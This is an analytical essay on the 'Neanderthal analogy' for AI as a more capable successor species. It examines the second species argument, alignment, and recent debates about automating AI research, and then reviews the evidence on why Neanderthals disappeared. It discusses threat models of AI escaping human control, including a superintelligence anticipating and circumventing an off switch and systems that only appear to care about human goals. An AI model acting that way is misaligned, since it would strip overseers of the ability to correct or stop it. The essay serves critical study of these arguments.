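# The Neanderthal analogy for AI as a more capable successor species

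## What the analogy says and who has used it

The Neanderthal analogy compares humans facing artificial intelligence (AI) today to Neanderthals facing *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years. They vanished roughly 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their lands, and researchers still disagree about why. Writers who use the analogy argue that a species that builds something more capable than itself should expect to vanish too, or at least fear that outcome enough not to build it casually.

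Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, used the analogy in February 2023 in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. In it, a tribe of Neanderthals welcomes *Homo sapiens* into its camp, offers food and a place by the fire, and looks forward to "all the advances in hunting" that the guests will make possible. Microsoft had just released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, and users were posting exchanges in which it demanded their obedience. Hoel was worried about Sydney's successors and about companies that would release such a system, though he thought Sydney itself was not coherent or intelligent enough to threaten the world.

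Hoel writes that nine human species existed 300,000 years ago and only ours is left. He thinks our ancestors probably killed the rest, but allows that they may simply have hunted better and filled the same niche. Either way, he argues, a small difference was enough. Those rivals shared more than 99% of our DNA, whereas an AI system shares none and can be copied a million times. He concludes that because creating a competitor to our own species carries large and unknown risks, the public and the government should decide whether to do it, after long debate, and that companies trying to build a better search bar have no right to make that choice alone.

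That is a more modest claim than a forecast of extinction. Hoel said he was not fully confident in any of the standard thought experiments about runaway machines, and he did not base his argument on them. His argument therefore depends heavily on the prehistoric comparison.

The essay was also a call to activism. Hoel asked what someone convinced of the dangers of climate change should have done in 1970. He answered that a foolproof plan was neither available nor necessary, and that the first step was to apply pressure. He wanted panic, lobbying and outrage, and he suggested throwing soup at OpenAI's doors in imitation of climate protesters, whose attack on a van Gogh he had hated. He signed a petition to unplug Bing. In a footnote, he rejected violence as immoral and self-defeating. He thought containment was feasible because only a handful of companies could afford to train leading models,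 and he drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, which are expensive enough for states to restrict. He made the same case to the economist Russ Roberts in the EconTalk episode *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI*.

### The second species argument

Hoel's scene is one instance of a general argument. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, sets it out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.) With the steps numbered one by one, the argument is this:

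1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way.
2. Humans hold this position because they are more cognitively capable than other animals.
3. Therefore, if a new "species" surpasses humans in these abilities, the future will no longer be under human control, and most of the value it could have had will disappear.
4. AI will become that more capable "species".

It follows that humans will lose control to AI, and with it most of the future's potential value.

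Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 is a claim about causes and is much harder to establish because, as AI Impacts notes among its counterarguments, human dominance may owe more to culture, through which people store and pass on what they learn, than to individual cleverness. Step 4 is a forecast about technology.

Step 3 combines the claim that humans would lose control over the future with the claim that the future would lose most of its value. The first could be true without the second, since the being that took control might manage the future well. The second also requires the new "species" to want things that leave little room for what humans care about, and steps 1 and 2 don't show that it would. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more careful on this point in a 2020 version that AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that AIs will eventually outdo people at the tasks that let people keep control,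 and that *if* they do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

Loss of control does not have to mean extinction either. Gorillas survive in places that humans have left to them. The broader term for what the argument predicts is displacement, which means that one population loses numbers, resources or control to another, whether or not anyone is killed.

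### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence, a term used throughout the debate, means AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Journalists and campaigners use looser or stronger wordings. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, says it is usually defined as AI with an intellect beyond human capability, while the physicist Max Tegmark speaks of computers "vastly smarter than us in every way".

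The word "nearly" matters because intelligence is hard to put on one scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that a search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. Russell (2022) therefore argues in *If We Succeed* that AI will not overtake human intelligence at a single moment. By the time AI systems are general across all branches of thought, the speed, memory and input bandwidth of computers will already have put them far ahead of humans in many of those branches.

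Some sceptics, such as Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, go further and argue that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet this advantage has not helped chimpanzees. Russell's example shows that one party can dominate another without beating it on every measure, but it doesn't establish which measures count.

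Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. The website Keep the Future Human divides the problem of alignment into three parts: working out what "we" want, whether "we" means one company or all of humanity; building systems that regularly act on those wants; and making systems that care about those wants rather than just behave as if they do. The third is the most worrying under the second species argument, because good behaviour from a weaker AI system would be poor evidence about a stronger one if the weaker system only behaved as if it cared.

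Misalignment requires neither malice nor a spontaneous awakening, because people can give a machine a harmful objective themselves. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it. Power, on this account, is the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. If people specify the objective incompletely, as they nearly always will, a highly competent machine will pursue it at the expense of whatever they left out. Russell likens this to stories in which someone granted three wishes by a genie uses the third to undo the first two.

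Step 3 has a gap because the loss of most of the future's value depends on superintelligence both arriving and being badly misaligned. Hoel had little hope of preventing such misalignment by technical means. He compared perfect alignment to making sure that a genie grants each wish exactly as the wisher expected.

### Gorillas, Neanderthals and builders

Writers on AI risk often conflate three comparisons. In the first, a lineage gives rise to more capable successors by accident. In the second, two populations that developed separately meet in the same territory. In the third, a species deliberately builds something more capable than itself.

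Gorillas belong to the accidental case. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes what he calls the gorilla problem, which AI Impacts quotes. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Humans and gorillas descend from apes that lived roughly ten million years ago. One branch of their descendants led to us, and no ape planned or noticed it. Living gorillas are our cousins, not our ancestors, so even here the weaker species did not produce the stronger one. The comparison is most useful for showing the weaker species' position afterwards, since chimpanzees and other species, in Russell's words, "survive only because we deign to allow it".

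Neanderthals met *Homo sapiens* as a separate population and did not create them. The two lineages split more than half a million years ago. Neanderthals evolved in Eurasia and our own ancestors in Africa, and they came into prolonged contact when *Homo sapiens* spread north and east. The blog essay *We Are the Neanderthals* (Pinheiro 2026) applies the analogy to AI in this form, as an encounter between two kinds of human intelligence about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals could not have prevented *Homo sapiens* from existing and had no influence over what the newcomers wanted. Unlike gorillas, Neanderthals give the analogy a rival that was close to us in ability and way of life and is now extinct.

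People are designing AI systems deliberately, in stages, over decades, while arguing in public about whether they should. No other known species, including gorillas and Neanderthals, has done anything like this.

Hoel's scene gets around the difficulty by adding an invitation from the Neanderthals to the history, which stands for the decision to build AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, does the same with apes in a line that AI Impacts quotes: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Both images combine the outcome of a real case with a choice that only we face. This is legitimate in a warning, but the advice not to invite or invent a successor depends on that choice, and the evidence that things end badly comes from cases in which the losing side had no such choice.

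### How the idea developed

The fear of mechanical successors is older than the computer. In *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, a civilization halts progress on the technologies that threaten its survival, as Hoel describes it. Hoel borrowed a slogan from this tradition, the "Butlerian Jihad" of the *Dune* novels, for the movement he hoped to see.

In a 1951 lecture to a learned society in Manchester, which Russell quotes, the computer scientist Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a radio talk the same year, which Russell's 2019 article quotes in part, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by cutting their power at strategic moments, but said that even then humans "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He then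 compared the danger to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us.

In the mid-1960s, the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Turing, described how machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects it with the current idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. The size of the gap matters for the analogy, since Good expected the new machines to leave human intelligence far behind, while Hoel thinks that *Homo sapiens* may have been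 only slightly smarter than its rivals.

Good also thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) observes that most writers stop at that passage. Good's paper is now one of the standard sources for the case against building superintelligence, but it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good feared, on jefftk's tentative reading, that people would otherwise destroy themselves.

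*The Economist* ended its review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a remark, which Russell quotes, on the implications of "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". Bostrom mentioned Neanderthals in a talk the following year, when he asked why they or the chimpanzees had not flicked the off switch on humanity, given that they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do both much better. Bostrom's point is narrower than Hoel's, because it concerns whether the weaker side could stop the stronger one once it had arrived and doesn't depend on why the Neanderthals died out. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, also reasoned from a conflict between two species in a 2017 blog post, and concluded that people should merge with machines.

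The later versions, all collected by AI Impacts, differ over what makes the new "species" dangerous. Russell (2019) cited greater intelligence. Ngo (2020) cited greater capability at the particular tasks by which humans maintain control. Carlsmith (2024) assumed a second advanced species "more powerful than humans" and offered the result as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. Anyone who starts from intelligence still has to show that intelligence brings power, which is step 2. Ngo and Carlsmith avoid this step by including power in their descriptions of AI, but they then have to give a reason to think that AI will fit those descriptions.

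### Public use since 2025

The analogy reached a broad audience in October 2025, when several Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a statement on superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, backed the call and explained his reasons to a radio host in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*.

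Tegmark's central claim was that intelligence gives power. He said that tigers are in cages at the zoo because humans are smarter, and that things went badly for the Neanderthals for the same reason. This is step 2 of the second species argument, with the Neanderthals added as evidence. He presented this explanation of the Neanderthals' fate as settled, though specialists dispute it. He also said Turing had predicted that a "new species of superintelligent robots" would be in charge by default. Turing did make the prediction about control in the lecture that Russell quotes, but he spoke there only of machines.

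Tegmark's position did not depend on extinction. He told The World that he wanted his two-year-old son to have a meaningful future, and that he did not want people to become economically obsolete even if they survived. He argued that companies could build tools that people control, for purposes such as curing cancer or preventing traffic accidents, without building the smarter "species". When the host asked whether this could still be stopped, he gave the example of human cloning, which could have made a great deal of money but which societies stigmatized and then banned. He also compared the arrival of superintelligence to an invasion by aliens with better technology, although societies cannot ban an invasion as they banned cloning.

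By September 2026 the argument had a more specific target, the automation of AI research and development. Piper (2026) reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic intended to hand as much of this work as possible to AI, and that humans would have a rapidly shrinking role in it over the following two years. A week later Hoel published "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment", subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines". The title refers to the passengers who fought the hijackers of their plane on 11 September 2001. In 2023 Hoel had asked for panic first and plans later, but now he wanted to ban the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends.

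That step was no longer hypothetical. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic had reported in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

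Later that month an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpoge, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the hardest open problem in mathematics, and described guiding Claude through it. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, responded that the result, if others verified it, might begin an era of AI for which humans are not prepared. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang, whom Giella quotes, did not use the Neanderthal or gorilla comparison. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable "lazy thinking".

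## How the Neanderthals disappeared

Specialists have not agreed on why the Neanderthals disappeared, though Tegmark and Hoel each favoured an explanation. Specialists do know roughly when it happened, and that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had children together. The proposed causes are small and inbred populations, climate, disease, competition, absorption through interbreeding, and violence, and several of these could have acted together. Researchers usually call the *Homo sapiens* of this period "modern humans", since Neanderthals were human too.

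### Dates and overlap

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) places Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) dates their disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, but mentions possible signs that some groups survived in the Urals for several thousand years longer.

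Radiocarbon dates this old are easy to get wrong. The method measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in a bone, and after 40,000 years so little remains that a trace of modern carbon can make the bone look thousands of years too young. One Neanderthal bone from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, gave a radiocarbon age of 37,000 to 36,000 years, which would make this Neanderthal a very late survivor. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) attribute the young age to varnish on the bone. The bone's mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, is identical to that of another Goyet bone with a direct date of 43,000 to 42,000 years. The researchers also distrust the other Goyet dates younger than 40,000 years.

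Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, which gives an overlap with Neanderthals of about 7,000 years. Other estimates for Europe range from 5,000 to 15,000 years. But two populations can share a continent for that long without living side by side. In Belgium, which has an unusually dense cluster of late Neanderthal sites, dates on bone tools suggest that Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, by contrast, archaeologists found Neanderthal remains in the same layer as a bone they attribute to a modern human.

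### Population size

Geneticists estimate a population's effective size, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation by chance at the same rate. It is usually well below the real headcount. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites genetic estimates of 3,000 to 3,900 for the Neanderthals, from about 400,000 years ago almost until the end, and headcounts of 5,000 to 70,000. The archaeologist Penny Spikins, writing in the magazine Sapiens, puts the headcount at around 10,000 at any one time, with the nearest neighbouring group probably more than 100 kilometres away. Discover's *A Leading Theory Behind Neanderthal Extinction May Surprise You* quotes a researcher named Dusseldorp, who calls this "a precarious existence at the best of times".

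Estimates for modern humans in Eurasia vary even more, from a few thousand to millions, partly because some are of effective population size and others of total population. Amadei and colleagues consider it well established that modern humans greatly outnumbered Neanderthals, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred.

To look for changes in Neanderthal numbers over time, Fotiadou and colleagues sequenced ten new mitochondrial genomes and analysed them with 49 previously published ones. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to one maternal branch, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. The researchers inferred from the pattern of branching that the effective population of western Neanderthals fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago and reached a low near 42,000. This decline came a few thousand years after modern humans arrived. However, it is inferred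 from a single stretch of DNA, and a fall at that date would fit almost any of the proposed causes.

### Interbreeding

In 2010, Svante Pääbo and colleagues published the first draft of the Neanderthal genome and found that Neanderthals had passed DNA to the ancestors of people now living outside Africa. *Hominin Variability and Evolutionary Relationships at Guattari Cave*, a study of Italian fossils, relies on earlier genetic work to date this interbreeding to roughly 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, probably in southwestern Asia. It may have continued later. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues treat the estimated period of interbreeding as overlapping with the time of the Neanderthals they studied, who lived between 49,800 and 40,000 years ago.

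DNA flowed very unevenly between the two groups. Geneticists have sequenced the genomes of 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in 16 Neanderthals from roughly the last 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared.

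The test for recent modern human ancestry in late Neanderthals relies on DNA from a recent ancestor coming in long unbroken stretches, which get shorter as each generation reshuffles its chromosomes. The late Neanderthals lived at most 500 generations after the first possible contact. If their forebears had mixed with modern humans in that time, their genomes should contain several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic length. The longest candidate measured 0.41 centimorgans. Stretches this short could come from much older contacts, since there is separate evidence of contact more than 200,000 years ago, or from ancestors that the two populations shared.

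The imbalance may have arisen because the children of mixed couples grew up mostly in modern human groups, or because they fared worse among Neanderthals. It may also reflect where the sample comes from. Many of the newly sequenced individuals lived in northwestern Europe, but most of the interbreeding probably took place elsewhere, since the Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia than to that of one from Goyet in Belgium.

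### Small and inbred populations

Vaesen and colleagues modelled Neanderthal populations without modern humans to see whether they could have died out on their own. They assumed Neanderthals had the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers. One model calculates population growth from the chances of surviving and giving birth at each age. The other simulates every individual year by year, so bad luck with births, deaths or the balance of the sexes can accumulate. Before the researchers added any disadvantages, the population grew by about 0.8% a year.

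Vaesen and colleagues then added inbreeding to their model. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so the model adds infant deaths. When the simulated people carried as many harmful genes as modern humans do, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk of extinction, meaning that at least one of ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues concluded that inbreeding alone was unlikely to have caused the extinction. Even if the Neanderthals had consisted of a hundred isolated bands of 50, every band would have had to die out, and each had only about a one-in-ten chance of doing so.

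The Allee effect was far more dangerous. Ecologists use this name for the way in which growth can slow when a population becomes sparse, because mates are hard to find and there are too few people to hunt together or help with children. The model includes only the effect on breeding:

share of women giving birth in a year = *p* × *N* / (*N* + *A*)

Here *p* is the share of women who would give birth each year if the population were large, *N* is the number of people, and *A* is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set *p* at about one third, or one birth per woman every three years. A population of 1,000 always died out once *A* reached 301. At that strength, a quarter of the women give birth each year, so the interval between births rises from three years to four. The interval lengthens as the population shrinks, and with the same *A* and 200 people left, it would be between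 seven and eight years.

An average interval of four years is within the range of 2.3 to 5.4 years that anthropologists have recorded among living hunter-gatherers. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that a modest Allee effect would have been enough. The overlap also shows how sensitive the model is, since the hunter-gatherers with those longer intervals have not all died out. Nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals or modern humans, so the result shows that small numbers could have been sufficient under plausible conditions, but not whether those conditions held.

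A greater difficulty is explaining why Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, when their populations had already been small for more than 300,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive by luck for a very long time before it dies out. They add that modern human groups may have settled between Neanderthal groups and isolated them from one another, which would have made every problem of small numbers worse. On this account, modern humans hastened the extinction without competing with Neanderthals or being better than them at anything.

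DNA evidence from 2026 counts against one version of the inbreeding theory, that Neanderthal genomes steadily deteriorated. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations and found no significant increase. Their best-preserved individual, a Neanderthal from Goyet, also lacked the long identical stretches on paired chromosomes that result when close relatives have children. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia did have them. At El Sidrón in Spain, Spikins notes, 13 Neanderthals had 17 genetic deformities between them. Inbreeding was evidently a problem for some groups but not others. There is less evidence about the last Neanderthals, because the two best genomes from late Neanderthals, those from Goyet and Vindija, probably date from about 46,000 to 47,000 years ago, which is too early to show the collapse that Fotiadou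 and colleagues infer.

### Migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman included modern humans in a 2017 model but gave them no advantage. As Vaesen and colleagues summarize it, the model assumed that both populations lived in small bands and needed the same habitats, and that more people migrated from Africa into Europe than in the other direction. Each population grows and shrinks by chance. New arrivals from Africa can make up for losses among modern humans, but Neanderthals have no such reserve and cannot return once their last band is gone. For the same reason, a gambler with little money who keeps playing against a casino with unlimited money will go broke, even if every bet is fair.

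In the model, one population fully replaces the other without being any better at surviving. But the model cannot explain why Africa would have sent out more people than it received. Africa may have done so because it was larger and warmer, or because modern humans had found ways of life that supported more of them. In the second case, their abilities would have contributed to the replacement indirectly, by increasing their numbers. Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model assumes competition for habitats, although some archaeologists doubt that the two populations competed much.

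Degioanni and colleagues, in *Living on the edge*, instead asked what change in births or deaths would have driven Neanderthals extinct within 10,000 years. According to Amadei and colleagues' summary, a fall in women's fertility might have been enough. The calculation does not explain why fertility would have fallen.

### Climate

The best evidence that climate could devastate Neanderthals comes from an earlier crisis, which they survived. Fotiadou and colleagues mapped archaeological sites from 130,000 to 40,000 years ago in 10,000-year intervals. From about 80,000 years ago the sites became concentrated in a smaller area, and between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, during a severe glacial period, they were densest in southern France. Afterwards the sites spread across Europe again, and the maternal lineage of nearly all late Neanderthals spread too. Statistical checks suggested that uneven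 digging across regions does not explain the pattern.

It seems that cold reduced the Neanderthals to a refuge in southwestern France, from which their descendants repopulated the continent. A reconstruction of the area with a climate that suited them shows low points about 65,000 years ago and at the time of their disappearance, which supports climate as a contributing cause. But they recovered only the first time, and an obvious difference the second time was the presence of modern humans. Climate may have reduced their numbers while modern humans occupied the places from which they could have recovered. The maps cannot show what stopped the Neanderthals from returning, because they record only where people were.

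Spikins thinks that Neanderthals might have survived if sudden shortages of plants and animals had been less frequent. In her view, modern humans coped better because they had friends in distant groups who could share food and new techniques. A separate modelling study attributed the extinction of several human species to climate, but Zimmer reports in *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens' Cousins Extinct* that some experts thought the fossil record too unreliable to support that conclusion.

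### Disease

Modern humans may have carried infections to which Neanderthals had no resistance. Amadei and colleagues list this among the environmental explanations, and Vaesen and colleagues cite proposals including a virus and a brain disease related to mad cow disease. The idea is plausible because modern humans lived in larger and better-connected groups, where infections spread more easily. Spikins argues that Neanderthals' isolation normally protected them from epidemics. Isolation could have left them with little immunity when modern humans arrived, but it would also have made it harder for infections to spread between Neanderthal groups.

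Disease is a reasonable guess at why the Neanderthals disappeared, but there is little evidence for or against it. Skeletons and stone tools cannot settle the question, because most fast-acting infections kill before they mark the bones. None of the models discussed here includes disease.

### Competition

*Living on the edge* calls competition for food the most commonly accepted explanation. On this view, modern humans had better tools, a wider diet or larger social networks, so they took more food from the same land, and the Neanderthals could have died out without being attacked. This fits the evidence that the two populations hunted in the same regions and that the Neanderthals declined after modern humans arrived.

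It is hard to show that the advantage existed at the time. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* lists findings that complicate the claim, including Neanderthals' flexible diet, complex technology and signs of symbolic behaviour. Several mathematical models predict extinction through competition, but Vaesen and colleagues point out that these models assume modern humans were superior. Such models can show how quickly an advantage of a given size would lead to extinction, but not that modern humans had one. Whether modern humans were more intelligent is a separate dispute.

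Modern humans did not succeed everywhere either. Amadei and colleagues note that groups who reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago seem to have died out. According to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, some early modern humans in Eurasia contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of people alive today. If a general superiority decided the outcome, it took a long time to do so, and not every group that had it survived.

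### Assimilation

Assimilation is the disappearance of a population through interbreeding with a larger one. Amadei and colleagues built a model to find out whether it could have been enough by itself. They begin with a Neanderthal group of constant size. Every so often a few modern humans join, replacing the same number of residents, and have children with the others. Neither side's genes are better for survival. If newcomers make up a fraction *x* of the breeding adults each time, then after *j* rounds the remaining share of Neanderthal genes is

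(1 − *x*)^*j*

Suppose two of a group's 30 breeding adults are newcomers in each round of immigration. After ten rounds, half of the original gene pool remains. After 77 rounds, only 0.5% remains, which takes about 11,500 years at one round every 150 years. This process requires no early deaths, and the group's total size never falls. Across the range of values that Amadei and colleagues consider reasonable, near-total replacement takes 10,000 to 30,000 years.

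The model works only if the supply of modern humans is practically unlimited, so it assumes the difference in numbers that other theories are meant to explain. It also needs more time than most estimates of how long the two populations overlapped in Europe. Amadei and colleagues get around this by counting contacts elsewhere, especially in the Levant, where the two may have met much earlier.

A more serious problem is that late Neanderthals did not carry the large amount of modern human DNA that general mixing would have given them. Amadei and colleagues knew that the Vindija Neanderthal had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a far older individual from the Altai. They suggested that such late Neanderthals came from isolated groups that had escaped the mixing. Since then, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have found no recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16 late Neanderthals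 with suitable data. This suggests that most late Neanderthals had escaped the mixing, at least in the parts of Europe where the bones were found.

The DNA evidence fits better with modern human groups absorbing Neanderthals than with the reverse. If Neanderthals or their mixed children joined modern human groups, modern humans would have Neanderthal ancestry and the remaining Neanderthals would not have modern human ancestry, which is what the DNA shows. Neanderthal groups could have lost members in this way until they were too small to continue. But the DNA does not show how many people moved, so it cannot establish whether this was a major or minor cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

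An earlier model of interbreeding shows the risk of relying too heavily on any of these calculations. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*, published in 2004, simulated modern humans spreading into land where Neanderthals already lived. The newcomers were few at the edge of the expansion, so even a little interbreeding should have given their descendants a lot of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. Geneticists have found none in living people, and the paper concluded that the two populations had not mixed in Europe. Six years later the Neanderthal genome showed that they had interbred, and geneticists have since found a modern human from Romania with a recent Neanderthal ancestor. In the 2004 model the residents' genes largely replaced those of the newcomers, while in Amadei and colleagues' model the reverse happens, largely because the models make different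 assumptions about who moves into whose group.

### Violence

A few decades ago, most scientists would have described the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans as a nightmare, according to Popular Science's *What Modern Humans Can Learn From The Neanderthals’ Extinction*. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, told the magazine that a holocaust was "quite possible". The argument relied heavily on timing, since Neanderthals disappeared soon after modern humans arrived. For a long time no other explanation seemed available, but now there are several.

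At Goyet, someone cut up the bodies of Neanderthals and apparently ate them. Those whom geneticists have sequenced were women, adolescent girls and young boys, none of them closely related, and chemical traces in the bones indicate that they came from elsewhere. They may have been victims of an attack on outsiders. But if the dates on the Belgian bone tools are right and modern humans had not yet arrived, the attackers were other Neanderthals.

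The genetic evidence fits matings between Neanderthal men and modern human women better than the traditional story of conquest, in which modern human men raped Neanderthal women. *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation* reports that Neanderthals had proportionally more modern human DNA on the X chromosome than on their other chromosomes. Natural selection does not explain the excess well, because most of it lies outside the parts of the chromosome that matter for survival. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so modern human mothers would have passed on more X-chromosome DNA than modern human fathers. The evidence cannot show whether the partners were willing, and the DNA must come mainly from contacts long before the disappearance, because late Neanderthals had no recent modern human ancestors.

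Killing could still have mattered a great deal. In Vaesen and colleagues' basic model, the population grows by only 0.8% a year, so in a band of 50 people, one additional death every two and a half years would cancel that growth. Occasional raids could cause that many deaths over many generations and leave archaeologists almost nothing to find, but so could hunger or a recurring illness. Because any of these could account for so few extra deaths, it is very hard to tell violence apart from the other causes.

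Hoel may therefore be right that our ancestors killed the Neanderthals, but the evidence does not show that they probably did. His alternative, that modern humans were better hunters, also gives them an advantage. In Kolodny and Feldman's model and that of Vaesen and colleagues, the Neanderthals disappear even though modern humans have no advantage in ability. So nobody can infer a difference in ability just because one population vanished and the other did not, though the models do not prove that the two were equals.

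### Extinction theories as a mirror

When the evidence allows so many explanations, people may choose among them for reasons other than the evidence. The historian Peter Sahlins argues in *Neanderthals Among Us* (2026) that people have long used Neanderthals to examine themselves. In an excerpt from the book, *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* (2026), he says he thinks theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produces them.

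People have interpreted Neanderthals through their own concerns since workers found the first recognized skeleton in 1856. The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow decided that it belonged to a Cossack with rickets and arthritis, and attributed the heavy brow to frowning in pain. The New York Review of Books recounts this story and comments that each generation "has remade the Neanderthals in its own image". The climate theory is a more recent example. The researchers whose work Zimmer reported presented their results as an ominous warning about global warming.

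Sahlins most harshly criticizes the conquest story, in which clever newcomers with superior weapons replace a more primitive people. In Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, he calls it a "colonial fable" that scientists and novelists inherited from the late nineteenth century. Tegmark's version and Hoel's campfire scene are both recognizably this story. Both writers were afraid of a smarter rival, and they chose the explanations in which a more capable rival caused the Neanderthals' disappearance.

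That is a good reason to check their account against the archaeology, but a theory that attracts people through fear can still be true. People also have motives for favouring the gentler theories. In *When Neanderthals and Modern Humans Coexisted*, Zwart, Peeters and colleagues (2026) describe how archaeologists and novelists have moved from conquest towards interaction and exchange, and they welcome the change partly because it encourages a more inclusive idea of humanity today. If Sahlins's argument counts against Tegmark's story of conquest, it counts equally against this account.

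The criticism matters most for Tegmark's argument, which depends on one particular explanation of the Neanderthals' disappearance being correct. It barely affects Bostrom's question about the off switch.

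## Whether greater intelligence gives one species power over another

Tegmark's explanation of the Neanderthals' fate assumes that modern humans were more intelligent and that the more intelligent species generally prevails. Anthropologists have looked for a difference in intelligence in skulls, genes and archaeological sites, and have so far found evidence of a small one at most. The second assumption is also open to question, because intelligence and power do not reliably go together in other animals, and humans may owe much of their power to culture.

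### Neanderthal brains

Neanderthal brains were on average slightly larger than ours. Their skulls were longer and lower, which many researchers took as a sign of poorer language, planning or memory. No Neanderthal brain survives, so anthropologists infer the brain's shape from the inside of the skull.

*Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues, 2018) estimated the brain shapes of four Neanderthals and four early *Homo sapiens* from their fossil skulls. The researchers averaged the brain scans of 1,185 living people and used a computer to deform this average brain to fit each skull. Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps with movement, language and memory, had 12.7% of the volume of the cerebrum, the main part of the brain, in Neanderthals,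 compared with 13.5% in early *Homo sapiens*. Living people with relatively large cerebellums did better on tests of attention, language and memory, so the researchers suggested that the difference might have helped *Homo sapiens* replace the Neanderthals.

Four skulls are a small sample, and the link between cerebellum size and ability is weak. The strongest correlation, with scores on a test of attention and inhibition, is about 0.13, so cerebellum size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in those scores.

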